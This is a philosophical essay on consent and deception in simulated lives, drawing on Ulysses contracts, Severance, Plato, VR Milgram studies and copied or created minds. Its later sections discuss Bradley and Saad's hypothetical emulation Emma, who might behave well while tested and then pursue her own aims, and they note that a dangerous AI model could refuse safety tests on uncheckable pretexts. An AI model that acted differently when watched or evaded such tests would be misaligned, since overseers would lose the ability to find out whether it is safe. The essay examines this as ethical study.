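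### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, is a document in which a psychiatric patient asks doctors to treat her later, even if she refuses treatment then.

Patients have good reasons to want a Ulysses contract. The law usually permits compulsory treatment only when someone's health is at risk of significant harm. Matthé Scholten, quoted by Ruhr University Bochum (2023), says that social and financial damage often comes earlier and that patients regret it afterwards. Someone with bipolar disorder might spend her savings during a manic episode long before a doctor could legally intervene. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, argue that people at risk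 of spiralling in this way deserve a way to protect their autonomy.

This is the closest thing in medicine to what Mara wants, because she too is asking other people to disregard what a later self would say. But people still dispute the moral force of these contracts, even for patients, and Mara's bargain lacks several of the features that make them defensible.

The most important difference is the condition that brings a Ulysses contract into effect. Brenna, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Steering clear of Akrasia* that signers give up their power to object if they lose decision-making capacity. A doctor therefore has to assess the patient before overriding her. Unlike Ulysses on the mast, the inhabitant of a simulation can judge well but doesn't know where she is. A doctor would find her competent, so a contract with this condition would never come into effect.

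Standing and Lawlor also want people to be free to change or cancel their contracts later. A patient between episodes can reread her contract, remember how the last hospital stay went and cancel it. Mara has no such intervals unless the creator schedules them. Many patients who want these contracts also know from earlier episodes what they do when they are manic, but Mara has never been the woman she is making arrangements for.

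Duration matters too. *Ulysses revisited (2024)* describes Ulysses contracts as covering a temporary loss of competence, and the patient can expect to be herself again when it ends. Mara's contract covers thirty years of a different outlook on life, and in variant B nobody returns with her memories.

The creator could supply some of the other safeguards that researchers recommend, such as informed consent, help with drafting and independent review. These make the document more likely to reflect what Mara means, but they don't give her authority over a later self who is competent.

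A contract that respected the same limits would be much narrower. Mara could ask the creator to override the inhabitant's wishes only while severe depression or psychosis made her unable to decide, and to tell her the truth if she objected at any other time. Few creators would want this contract, since the inhabitant could disrupt the simulation by objecting whenever she was able to decide.

### *Severance*

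The television series *Severance* is about people who agree to a life that someone without their memories has to live. Employees of a company called Lumon have a chip put in their brains that makes them forget their lives outside when they arrive at work and forget work when they leave. The characters call the self at work the "innie" and the self at home the "outie". Mark, the main character, chose the procedure so that for eight hours a day he wouldn't grieve for his wife.

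A new employee, Helly, hates the job and repeatedly asks to resign, but only her outie can approve the request. The outie refuses in a recorded message, telling Helly, "I am a person. You are not." Buchanan and Brock's property right would apply only if this claim were true, and Helly's behavior clearly shows that it is false.

In *Severed Minds*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Jeremy Davis argues that innies and outies are different people because their memories, desires and relationships are completely separate. Since only the outie agreed, he treats the procedure as a way of creating a person. He thinks it is wrong to create someone whose life will have no autonomy and won't be worth living. Innies do nothing but work, can't form lasting relationships outside the office and get none of the benefits of their labor, so he compares them to slaves.

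The opposing case starts from the facts that the innie and the outie share a body and that the chip operates within a single brain, as Herring notes in *The secret at the heart of Severance*. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022) sets out the view that the two are parts of one whole and that the surgery doesn't create a new person. On that view, severance affects only the person who chooses it, and others shouldn't interfere.

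Helly should be able to leave whether or not she and her outie are the same person. If they are, she is an adult who took a job and now wants to quit, and her employer should let her. When a choice affects only the person making it, that is as good a reason to let her reverse it as to let her make it. If they are two people, one woman has signed another up for work without asking her.

The same reasoning applies to the inhabitant. If she is Mara, she is entitled to reconsider, and if she is someone else, Mara couldn't agree on her behalf. Helly has asked to leave and the inhabitant never has, but Helly knows that she has an outie and whom to ask.

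Davis's complaint about the quality of an innie's life is harder to bring against Mara's creator. The inhabitant has evenings and weekends, may have a long marriage, close friends and work she loves, and is as free as anyone in everyday matters. She also can't rest her whole case on never having agreed to exist. A critic at TV Obsessive observes that none of us agreed to exist, and that an innie's lack of freedom seems more relevant. The inhabitant lacks freedom in one very large matter, whether her life should continue on these terms.

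### The Myth of Er

In the Myth of Er, which closes the *Republic*, Plato describes souls who choose a life and then forget choosing it. Socrates tells the story of Er, a soldier who dies in battle, sees the afterlife and revives. Er reports that souls draw lots for the order in which they will choose their next lives. A speaker sets out models of lives, far more than there are souls, and announces, "The responsibility lies with the one who makes the choice; the god has none." After each soul has chosen, one of the Fates makes the choice irreversible. The souls then drink from a river that makes them forget everything.

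The speaker announces that the chooser is responsible and that the god is not. These claims need separate tests, because two parties can both be responsible for the same thing.

The classicist Julia Annas doubted the claim about the chooser. According to Fahey (2018), in *A Defense of the Gods*, she thought that people who can't remember their past selves are in a sense not the same people, and that this must weaken any feeling that they are responsible for what they are like. Ronald Johnson replied that Plato shows no sign of separating the soul from the "I". Michael Inwood suggested that the river is there to explain why nobody remembers past lives, and that souls might recover their memories after death.

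The story supports Inwood on this last point. Ajax refuses another human life because he remembers losing a contest for a dead hero's armor, and Odysseus picks a quiet private life because he remembers what he suffered. The arrangement therefore looks more like variant A than variant B. A soul might accept that it chose badly once it has its memories back, but a living person can't. Locke asked how punishing someone for things he can't remember doing differs from his "being created miserable", and a man living out a wretched life after drinking from the river could ask the same.

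The souls' freedom to choose is also in doubt. Most of them follow the habits of their last life, and McAleer, in *Are We There Yet?*, wonders how responsible they can be if their characters determine their choices. This is less of a problem for Mara, who had a month to ask questions. The models also leave out the state of the soul, because the life a soul chooses will change it. Similarly, Mara's creator can describe a life's likely events more reliably than the woman those events will produce.

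Plato's claim about the god is much weaker. The soul who chooses first grabs the greatest tyranny without looking closely. When he examines it properly, he finds he is fated to eat his own children, and he beats his breast and blames everyone but himself. He was careless, but he learns his fate before he drinks, while he still knows what he chose and why. Nobody offers to let him choose again, and no soul in the story may decline a life altogether. The god's servants put the tyrant's life among the models, hold him to it and then make him forget it.

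Mara's creator behaves better in some ways, because it lets her read the plan and say no, but it is still responsible for what it does after she says yes. A climber who hires a guide for a dangerous ridge is responsible for choosing the ridge, but the guide must still turn back if the weather becomes deadly. The creator runs the world for thirty years, could stop at any point, and every day keeps the inhabitant from learning where she is.

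When Mara wakes in variant A and complains about the grief, the creator can fairly reply that it warned her and she accepted. It can't say this to the inhabitant in year twelve, who never heard the warning. The woman who wakes in variant B hasn't heard it either, so in that variant the creator can never give this answer to anyone who remembers the choice.

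## Ways to enter a simulation without being deceived

Mara loses most of her protections because she forgets. Research rules permit deception only where no honest method would work. Before designing guardians and exit signals, a creator should therefore ask whether she has to forget. Yudkowsky described two ways a person could keep the knowledge that their life is simulated without it spoiling that life.

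### Overlay consent

Yudkowsky imagined a Buffy fan whose mind has a protected core that works like Buffy's. Any thought or feeling that depends on Sunnydale being real runs its course in the core as if the truth were unknown, and leaves memories. The fan's own awareness continues around the core, so the fan still knows that the world is simulated.

This outer self can stop the simulation, and unlike an outside guardian, it feels what the character feels and doesn't have to guess. If the outer self and the character make up a single mind, the creator deceives nobody, just as an actor who weeps on stage still knows he is on a stage.

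Acting is the closest people can now come to entering a simulation without being deceived. *Shock Treatment* describes how fourteen professional actors developed characters with a director and then went through Milgram's procedure in role. The researchers still withheld some of the context from them.

An actor's character has no feelings apart from the actor's, but the protected core might. Suppose Buffy lies awake, terrified that she will die tomorrow. If the fan's knowledge can reach her, her terror eases and he doesn't get the experience he wanted. If it can't, she is as frightened as she would be after a complete erasure, even though another part of the same mind knows better. If the core is a subject in its own right, the creator is now deceiving Buffy instead of the fan. Yudkowsky wanted a "smooth blend" of the fan and Buffy, but the worst suffering would occur in the part that the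 design protects most.

Asking the fan afterwards what it was like might help to show how many subjects there were. If he says "I watched her being frightened" rather than "I was frightened", that suggests two subjects rather than one. But he will have Buffy's memories by then, so he might say "I was frightened" even if there were two. If there were two, his power to stop the simulation also let him end Buffy's world without asking her.

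Stirling Westrup (2000) replied that he had always pictured sub-selves this way when they had to act as if they were autonomous, for instance while doing anthropological research on humans. The more autonomous a sub-self is, the harder it is to deny that it is a subject.

### Changing the emotional response

Later the same day, Yudkowsky suggested changing the entrant's emotions and leaving his beliefs alone. Normally the thought "it's not real" suppresses a person's emotional response to a scene. The creator would remove that effect during the simulation. The fan would know throughout that Sunnydale is simulated and would grieve there anyway, much as someone with a phobia fears a spider he knows is harmless. His mind would also have to store the altered response with each memory. Otherwise he might later remember that none of it was real, and the memories would no longer move him.

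Yudkowsky thought this method was ethically much simpler than the others and would be enough for 99 percent of practical purposes. The inhabitant believes the truth and can stop whenever she likes, and the creator deceives no one about the world.

A participant who knows she is in a simulation and is free to leave may still find it hard to do so, because people often act on what they know only when it moves them. If knowing that the world isn't real no longer affects her, she might sit through misery she would otherwise have left. The creator should therefore make sure that this knowledge can still make her want to leave, and let her try leaving during a short stay before she commits to a long one.

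By 2001, Yudkowsky was also listing milder steps. A fan of Buffy could live in her world with his own mind, adopt her outlook, take on her memories, or push his own memories to the back of his mind, as long as he kept enough of them to give "continuous informed consent". A creator could start with the mildest step and go further only if the fan still found the experience disappointing.

### Brown's objection

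Brown worried that outside knowledge would spoil simulations of economics or politics. He answered that changing participants' emotions would work only for role-playing, because what they know would still affect their decisions. For example, a woman who knows that her money will vanish in year thirty has no reason to save for her old age in year twenty-nine, however attached she feels to the money.

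Someone who enters for the experience mainly wants to feel certain things, and the altered responses can produce those feelings. A researcher often wants to know what people will decide, which depends on what they believe. The case for memory erasure is therefore stronger in research, where the rules against deception are also strictest.

Brown preferred the overlay, partly because a large mind could use it to "be" an entire population at once. But the characters would produce good data only if they reasoned without the outside knowledge. The more completely they did that, the more they would resemble deceived subjects, and one mind's consent would then have to cover all of them.

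Researchers can sometimes avoid deceiving participants by making the stakes real. In *When the brain says "No!"*, a brain-imaging study of obedience, participants decided whether to give another person a real, mildly painful shock, and earned five cents for each shock they gave. The researchers still misled them about the orders they heard, which were recordings made to sound live. The creator of a simulation for studying trade could tell the inhabitants everything and let them keep part of their earnings when they left.

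### How people respond to a scene they know is unreal

Knowing that a scene is unreal weakens people's reactions less than one might expect. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) rebuilt Milgram's set-up in a small room whose walls were screens showing a three-dimensional scene that shifted as the participant's head moved. The 34 participants, recruited at University College London, tested a computer-generated woman on pairs of words. Each time she gave one of her 20 wrong answers, they were supposed to turn up the voltage and press a shock button. They all knew that she wasn't real and that they could stop at any time.

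Twenty-three of them saw and heard her. She protested more and more, demanded that the experiment stop, and slumped forward at the second-to-last shock. The other eleven saw her only during the introductions. After that, her answers appeared as text, without protests.

| | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Had wanted to stop | 12 | 1 |
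| Average heart rate at rest, early in the test and late in the test | 70, 74 and 78 | 78, 82 and 79 |
| Typical (median) wait when she didn't answer question 28 | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Read question 28 out again | 8 | 0 |

Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress, was also higher around the shocks in the group that could see her, mainly around the later shocks. Two people admitted that they had emphasized the right answers to help her. It is especially striking that people waited to give her more time to think, since a computer graphic doesn't need it.

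The reactions were weaker than those of Milgram's participants. All six people who quit early were in the larger group, but chance alone would have put them all there about one time in thirteen if the same six would have quit in either group. The difference in how many people wanted to stop is more convincing, although five of the twelve who wanted to stop knew Milgram's study well. The two groups also differed in several ways at once, so the results can't separate the effect of seeing the woman from the effect of her protests. The test lasted only about ten minutes, and people who react this way at first might lose interest over several years.

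Some participants told Slater and colleagues that they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. This reassurance may have helped them do something they would have refused to do to a real woman, which is the kind of distortion Brown meant.

A later version gives him more support. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, put 40 male students through a similar test with a virtual man. The students tended to read the right answer more loudly than the wrong ones, and the difference was about two to three decibels larger than in a control group who read the same words with no learner present. The control group was older and took part later, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests the students were trying to help. Even so, 34 of the 40 continued to the end, compared with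 26 of 40 in Milgram's first study. They did so although the experimenter put much less pressure on them.

Changing times probably don't explain the difference. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues recently ran an obedience study with simulated shocks outside virtual reality and found a level of obedience close to Milgram's. People who know that the victim is virtual seem to stay uneasy but become more willing to carry on.

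This unease may not be a sign of caring. According to *Is it the real deal?*, a review of how people perceive virtual characters, brain activity during the virtual obedience scene varied with people's distress but not with their concern for the victim. The students who emphasized the right answers may have cared about the virtual man, or they may have wanted to stop hearing him complain. If unease isn't caring, that would be a problem for someone who hopes to love a husband she knows is simulated.

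More recent research leaves open whether people make the same decisions in virtual reality as they would in real life. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers, including one experiment in which 70 percent of people pushed a virtual man off a footbridge to save others, while only 20 percent endorsed doing so in a written version. Virtual reality may have revealed what people would really do, or they may have pushed because they knew the man wasn't real. Nobody can run the real version to find out. *Dishonesty Tendencies in Testing Scenarios Among Students with Virtual Reality* (2026), a study of cheating, reports that participants felt no pressure because the exam wasn't real, and that telling them the researchers were recording their screens may have changed how they behaved.

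A careless simulation can also fail to produce the emotional response. In *Comparing experience intensity of AR and VR for contrasting phobia stimuli*, one participant who saw virtual rubbish in a real, clean classroom said that "it just feels fake". Professional rugby players in *Inducing and measuring identity levels in professional rugby players* found a virtual match less plausible than aspiring professionals did. Someone who knows the real situation well may need a better simulation or a greater change to their emotions.

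Keeping people informed doesn't make every experience acceptable. Pucci and Gagliardi cite critics who think Slater's experiment could traumatize people even though it was virtual. They also cite a proposed rule that if it would be wrong to give someone an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a convincing virtual setting. The rule seems right about distress but too strict about danger. Sending someone across a real plank between two towers would be wrong largely because she might fall to her death, and a virtual plank doesn't carry that risk.

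### Telling inhabitants that their world may be simulated

A creator who can't tell inhabitants the truth could at least give them reason to doubt. The creator could make sure every child learns at school that the world may be simulated, or leave evidence for anyone who looks hard enough.

How much they learn depends on who tells them. Suppose an inhabitant starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that her world is simulated. Then a voice from the sky announces that it may be. If every simulated world has such a voice but only one ordinary world in a thousand does, her estimate should rise to about 99 percent:

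0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

The voice said "may", but it has as good as confessed. Now suppose she reads the same claim in a philosophy book instead, and nine ordinary worlds in ten contain such books. Her estimate should barely move:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

To keep her in doubt, the creator has to use a source that seems to have no special knowledge, so she has no reason to treat the claim as a promise.

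A warning helps a research subject much more than a reader of the philosophy book, because the subject can refuse to join, knows whom to tell if she wants to stop, and expects to hear the truth at the end. The reader has none of these protections. Yudkowsky wrote that if he were in a simulation whose inhabitants had no rights, there would be "very little that I can think of to do about it".

Doubt still has some value, because an inhabitant who has seriously considered that her world might be simulated is less deceived, and the truth might shock her less. But doubt can be unpleasant, particularly if it comes from noticing flaws in the world. *Presence Is Reality*, a paper comparing virtual and ordinary experience, reports that mismatches between the senses in virtual reality can, in extreme cases, cause something like derealization, the feeling that one's surroundings are unreal. Other inhabitants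 might also think that anyone who noticed the flaws was ill.

A better arrangement would be to tell the truth, in private, to anyone who sincerely asks whether the world is simulated, and to let them leave. This provides two of the things a warning does, someone to ask and a way out. It doesn't help people who never think to ask, including small children. In a shared world, someone who learned the answer might also tell their neighbors. The creator could prevent that by erasing the memory of the answer from anyone who stayed, but those people might then ask repeatedly without knowing that they had already decided to stay.

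### Where erasure would still be necessary

Most people who want an adventure, a tragedy or a few years in another century could probably have it without forgetting who they are. Memory erasure is necessary when believing the simulation is real is part of what the entrant wants or the researcher needs to observe. A man can't find out whether he would risk his life for a stranger if he knows he will wake up. Research on how people face death, or on whether a government would start a war that might destroy it, has the same problem, and researchers can't solve it with real stakes because they may not threaten participants with death.

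Few of these purposes require decades of false belief. To study panic on a sinking ship, a creator needs passengers to believe the ship is real for a few hours, and can restore their memories that evening. The false belief would have to last thirty years only if the creator were studying something that takes that long, such as how people come to regret the choices they made when young. To study how a religion spreads over several generations, a creator would also need inhabitants who were born in the simulation and had never agreed to anything.

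## Copies and minds created inside a simulation

Someone born in a simulation has not agreed to be there, and a copy of someone who agreed may not have agreed either. The copy's case (variant C) is easier than the new mind's (variant D) because the creator can ask the copy for her consent before erasing her memory.

### Whether Mara's consent covers the copy

Suppose Mara asks questions about the offer for a month, then signs, and the creator copies her an hour later. Both women remember the questions and the signing. If Mara's consent was good because a well-informed person had thought the offer over, the copy can claim that thinking as her own, because she remembers it as well as Mara does and it shaped her just as much.

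But both women remember agreeing that somebody else would enter the simulation. Mara signed expecting to sleep in her own bed that night, and the copy has the same expectation until she discovers that it is false. She is now the person for whom she remembers arranging thirty years in the simulation. Parfit's account of identity doesn't help the creator, because it doesn't count a later person as Mara if somebody else has an equal claim to be her.

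Suppose Mara would live the thirty years herself for no less than a million dollars, but would send a copy for ten thousand. The gap is a rough measure of how far she treats the copy's grief as someone else's. If the creator tossed a coin after the copying to decide which woman went in, Mara couldn't count on going home and would have to take the prospect of living that life more seriously. Her agreement would then cover the copy roughly as agreeing to draw lots covers losing. But someone who loses a draw usually knows it and can complain, whereas the copy will forget that there was a draw.

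The creator can ask the copy for consent before erasing anything, so it doesn't have to work out how far Mara's consent carries over. The copy is competent, knows the whole plan and has just learned that she is the copy. If she thinks it over and agrees, she becomes an entrant in her own right, and her case is much like variant A or B. If Mara's consent did carry over, the copy should confirm it, so a creator that won't ask because she might refuse already suspects that it didn't.

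The copy also needs an acceptable alternative if she refuses to enter the simulation. Mara has the house, the job and the passport, and her family expects only one woman to come home. If the copy's only other option is deletion, her consent means little more than the parents' signatures at Willowbrook. So Mara and the creator should agree beforehand on what a copy who refuses will receive. This could be a body, some money and a legal identity, or a life in a simulated world that she knows is simulated.

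Putting the copy in storage would only postpone the problem. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss whether saving backups of a digital mind would avoid the wrong of destroying it. They reply that making backups creates more minds, which may itself wrong those minds, and they ask what would keep the backups from eventually being destroyed. A creator could also keep making copies of Mara until one agreed. This is the same trick as erasing a refusal and asking again, except that each copy that refused would still exist and remember refusing.

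### Sending a copy instead of going

When Mara enters the simulation herself and the creator restores her memories, the woman who suffered also gets whatever she wanted from the simulated life. In variant C, the copy grieves, while Mara gets the fee or the satisfaction of having helped the research. Paying Mara more doesn't compensate the copy. Bradley and Saad make the general point that compensation doesn't transfer between lives, just as a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a stranger a generous present.

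Going in also takes three days of Mara's time and puts her memory at risk. Sending a copy requires almost nothing of her, so she has little reason to stop at one. A thousand copies would live a combined thirty thousand years while she spent three days at home.

Variant C is still better for Mara than variant B, in which deletion leaves nobody who remembers her first forty years. But the two variants can be exactly alike for the inhabitant. In both, a woman with no memory of Mara's life spends thirty years believing in a world that a creator built, and her experience does not depend on whether another Mara is at home. Someone who objects to variant C for the inhabitant's sake should therefore object to variant B for the same reason, even though in B the woman who signed appears to be the one who went in.

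The creator could make the two cases more like variant A by adding the copy's memories to Mara's afterwards. Mara would then remember every funeral, so she would probably think harder before agreeing. But merging would end the copy's separate life, so the copy would have to agree to it too.

### When there is nobody to ask

Nobody could have asked the inhabitant of variant D for consent before she existed. This is a problem if building her is part of a research project, because research on a person requires her consent before it begins. She can't consent until she has been built, and by then that part of the research is over. A review board that applied the rule literally would have to reject every such project.

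A creator needs further argument to rely on the comparison with parents, who don't need a fetus's permission to let it grow. The creator of a research simulation may be testing a hypothesis and comparing the simulated being with a control group, while pregnancy isn't an experiment. Parents can sometimes consent to research on a fetus, but they do so as its guardians, and the nearest thing to a guardian in variant D is the creator, which wants the study to go ahead.

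Asking during construction doesn't work either. If the creator repeated the question after adding each component until it got a sensible answer, it would still need a way to tell a real decision from words that the half-built system merely produced, and even a real refusal would come after most of the work. If the creator asks her once she is complete, a refusal also comes too late. She may be glad to exist, but the consent rule exists largely to protect people who would say no, and the creator can't know in advance that she isn't one of them.

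The paradox applies only to the decision to create the inhabitant. A rule that requires consent protects a person's control over what others do to her, and before she exists there is nobody whose control the creator could override. It makes more sense to judge that decision by other standards, such as whether her life is likely to be good. The deception, however, continues for thirty years after she comes into existence, and for most of that time the creator could ask whether she consents to its continuing, although asking would be inconvenient. If she begins life as an adult with invented memories, the creator could ask on the first morning. If she begins as a baby, it would have to wait until she was old enough to understand the question.

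### Whether she would have agreed

A creator may answer that the inhabitant would have agreed if anyone could have asked her, because her only alternative was not to exist. Most people are glad to be alive, and thirty years of love, work and some grief are much better than never existing.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued against this kind of reasoning in a 1999 paper about whether being born can wrong a child. In her main example, a man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighboring island, who are already comfortably off and whom he can't contact. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky admits that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have accepted the risk if Wealthy had asked him first. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy still wronged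 him.

Shiffrin contrasts this with a rescue. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to get him out of a burning car, because the injury prevents something worse. Wealthy injured a man who was doing fine in order to give him an extra benefit, and she holds that this generally requires the man's actual consent.

Someone who doesn't exist is in no danger and isn't missing anything, so creating her seems to resemble the gold case, not the rescue case. Shiffrin gives four reasons against presuming consent to being created. First, nobody suffers if the creator does nothing. Second, the harms of the life may be severe. Third, the created person can't escape that life without great hardship. Fourth, the presumption isn't based on anything about her in particular, unlike a doctor's presumption when treating an unconscious patient the way his family says he would want.

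The creator of a simulation is in a better position than parents on the third of these. Parents can't give a child a way out of the human condition, but a creator might be able to move the inhabitant to a gentler world, or tell her the truth and let her choose. This counts in the creator's favor only if it uses that power, which it doesn't in variant D.

The creator may also claim to be better placed on the fourth, because it designs her character and can know what she will be like before she exists. But it can also choose a character that would agree. Bradley and Saad discuss Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument. Its makers give it a deep desire to dive into the sun and send back data, and it believes that it has freely chosen the mission. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making it would be wrong if the mission were trivial enough, because the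 probe would show too little respect for itself. Bradley and Saad add that makers who install such values may wrong a mind by giving it no chance to reflect on them and change them. Unlike the inhabitant of variant D, though, Sun Probe knows how and why it was built, and it approves. Its makers are therefore more honest with it than the creator is with her, even if making it is morally doubtful.

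The argument from nonexistence also overlooks the creator's option to make the inhabitant and tell her the truth, rather than deceive her or not make her at all. The creator might reply that this option was never available, since an honest simulation would have been useless for the research and nobody would have paid for it. But even if she owes her existence to the plan to deceive her, by year twelve she already exists, and the creator's choice is now between telling her and continuing to lie. If it replies that it would switch her off sooner than tell her, that threat gives no reason to think she consents. The good of existing therefore justifies at most the first moment of the simulation, and each later year of deception needs its own justification.

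### What parents and creators may do

If creating someone without her consent were always wrong, having children would always be wrong. Shiffrin treats procreation as morally mixed. It may be permissible, but parents are answerable for the burdens that come with life. Most people would judge parents more leniently than that, and a creator who defends variant D will want the same leniency.

Some of it is fair, since it would be strange to accept a couple having a child who will certainly suffer at times and eventually die, but hold that nobody may ever make an equally happy mind in a computer. But Bradley and Saad list features that separate their imagined company from a typical couple, and several of these apply to Mara's creator. The creator makes her for what it can get out of her, and doesn't plan to love her or promote her happiness for her own sake. It can foresee particular harms and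 see that they aren't mainly for her benefit. If the creator is a company, it also can't say, as parents can, that raising her will make its own life more worthwhile.

None of these differences concerns lying, and parents don't normally have to hide what sort of thing their child is. A closer comparison would be a couple who adopt a baby and decide never to tell her she was adopted. They may give her a far better life than she would have had otherwise, and she may never find out. Their kindness matters a great deal, but few people would think it settles whether they may still lie to her when she is thirty.

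Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) offers creators a more promising defense. He accepts that building a conscious emulation, a computer model of a brain with a mind of its own, makes someone extremely vulnerable without her consent. By his starting definition, one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. An adult who boards a plane depends on the pilot for her life, but she chose to board, and the flight ends in a few hours. An emulation depends on others for everything, possibly for as long as it exists.

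Chomanski tests whether this vulnerability makes creation wrong by imagining a genie who offers a man named Balthasar a bargain. A frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop will grow into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but she will carry a hidden device that lets Balthasar alter her personality or kill her. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, but not in one where people enjoy making others suffer. Whether creation is wrong therefore depends on whether others can be expected to exploit the vulnerability. Since real people fall between these extremes, Chomanski looks to institutions to protect such beings, and he thinks several competing protectors would do this better than one central authority.

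This is a good reply to the claim that a creator may never make anyone who hasn't agreed, but it does less to justify deceiving them. In the story, Balthasar always acts justly, but we aren't told whether justice would let him hide the device from the child once she grew up. Chomanski also accepts that people can be more or less vulnerable. They are less vulnerable when more independent people can supply what they need, and when those who supply it have less discretion. An inhabitant who doesn't know that the creator exists can't look for another protector or challenge any decision, so the deception removes the two remedies that Chomanski's argument depends on. Outside guardians can provide some of this protection, but the inhabitant can't replace a bad one.

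Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, reject the idea that a creator in some sense owns a being because it made her. They hold, for artificial life in general, that a created being's debt to its makers for its existence doesn't lower its moral standing. In an earlier paper, which Chomanski quotes, Schwitzgebel and Garza wrote that whoever runs a simulated world has "the obligations of a god". On that view, the creator's power over the inhabitant increases what it owes her.

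### Emma

Bradley and Saad's main case combines the problems of copies and new minds. They imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma, an emulation of a human brain. Thousands of people volunteer for brain scans, and OpenMind sets many of Emma's parameters to the averages of those scans. Emma is incoherent at first. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she is in something like a dream or a psychosis, and after another million or so she can think clearly. By then, in the story, the science of consciousness gives strong reason to believe that she has experiences like a human's.

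OpenMind wants to be sure that Emma won't turn against humanity. If she knew when she was being tested, she could behave well until her release and then pursue her own aims. So the company often deceives her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, and offers her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, so that she can't build up a plan. It also puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her goals survive them.

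Some of the deception is meant to increase productivity and isn't for safety. OpenMind finds that Emma is most productive at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. Later it runs many copies of her, for about ten billion subjective years in total, in virtual worlds that the copies don't know are sealed. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this history, including deception, brainwashing, surveillance and the destruction of many separate Emmas. The story shows what a developer would have to avoid or justify, though they don't present it as a forecast.

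The volunteers' agreement to the scans doesn't extend to Emma, for reasons stronger than those in variant C. Mara's copy remembers agreeing, but Emma begins as an average of thousands of people, with hardly any beliefs, so she has no agreement to inherit. The volunteers were also deciding about their own brains. An article from the Prindle Institute on experiments with donated brain tissue points out that if people think of a brain as a someone, consent to ordinary testing may not be enough. Researchers might need the kind of consent they would need to clone the donor or to create a child from the donor's reproductive cells. Even if the volunteers had given that consent, it wouldn't permit OpenMind to deceive Emma, just as a sperm donor's consent doesn't permit a clinic to lie to the child for the rest of her life.

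OpenMind could still argue that it harms Emma without wronging her, since her life is good on balance and the realistic alternative was not to create her. It could add large amounts of pleasure to ensure that her life is good. Bradley and Saad give three answers. First, farmers could give every cow a happy life before slaughter, but most buyers prefer cheaper meat, and the market for digital workers would probably work the same way. Second, benefits don't normally cancel wrongs. In an example they quote from Schwitzgebel, supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't excuse punching her in the nose afterwards. Third, later pleasure can't benefit the early Emmas whom OpenMind has already deleted.

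The answer about the pay rise matters most for variant D. OpenMind can reply that the colleague could have had her pay rise without the punch, whereas Emma could not have had her life without the tests. That may be true of her creation and earliest training, but she could do the office work after being told what year it was, perhaps a little more slowly. The same objection applies to Mara's creator when an inhabitant already exists.

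Emma's makers may also offer the excuse that honest testing would endanger humanity, or that a less scrupulous rival would get there first. Bradley and Saad are wary of both claims, partly because a race in which every company reasons this way produces the danger they all cite. But they don't say that such treatment could never be justified. Most creators of simulated lives couldn't offer the same excuse, because someone who builds a world to study trade or sell holidays isn't preventing a catastrophe.

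OpenMind might try to get Emma's consent instead. Bradley and Saad point out that the process that shapes her has to start before she can agree to it, and that consent must be informed, which conflicts with deceiving her. They also think that consent engineered by a company, for treatment that mostly benefits others, needs unusually good evidence behind it, just as doctors require stronger evidence of consent for donating a kidney to a stranger than for a routine procedure. Since OpenMind keeps altering her mind, her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she agrees at the next.

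### Experiments on present AI systems

AI developers already test their systems in invented situations, and some of these tests resemble Emma's. People disagree about whether the systems have interests that a test could harm. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, write that recent research suggests conscious AI systems may be possible to build now or soon. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both sceptics of AI consciousness and those sympathetic to it claim more than the evidence supports, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position.

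Uncertainty doesn't remove the question. Bradley and Saad say that Emma's treatment would still need justifying if there were only a 1 percent chance that she had interests comparable to a human's. One stage of her testing takes about ten million subjective years, so by a simple expected-value calculation the risk is equivalent to:

0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 years

of such treatment for someone who certainly has those interests. Emma is a detailed model of a human brain, though, and it doesn't follow that the same 1 percent is right for a present chatbot, whose test may last a few minutes.

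Some people who work on AI safety have proposed a lightweight review board for experiments on AI systems. It would look at planned tests, suggest ways to make them less harmful and perhaps have someone watch for signs of distress while they ran. Developers run a single model as many separate instances, each with its own conversation. The people proposing the board suggest that if these instances count as different AIs, one instance's consent should not bind later ones. This is the same conclusion as in variant C, but it is easier to apply here because the developer can ask each instance with very little effort.

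A model with dangerous aims would have good reason to refuse the tests that might expose it, and it could give an excuse that nobody can check, such as that the test would feel unbearable. The proposal therefore does not include a general right to refuse. This is a large departure from the rules for human subjects, and only the danger of leaving a harmful system untested makes it defensible. That danger does not excuse a developer who avoids asking for a model's consent because the answer might be awkward.

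A related proposal is that a company that deceives its models for safety reasons should tell some copies what it is doing and let them object or negotiate. These copies would act as Aunt Mabel does in Clarke's example, hearing the whole plan and speaking for someone who can't be told. They should know the deceived copy's preferences better than an aunt could. But an instance with different instructions and a different conversation history might not share those preferences, and the copy that hears the truth isn't the one that will be deceived. It is in the same position as Mara when she goes home, so its approval deserves some of the same suspicion.

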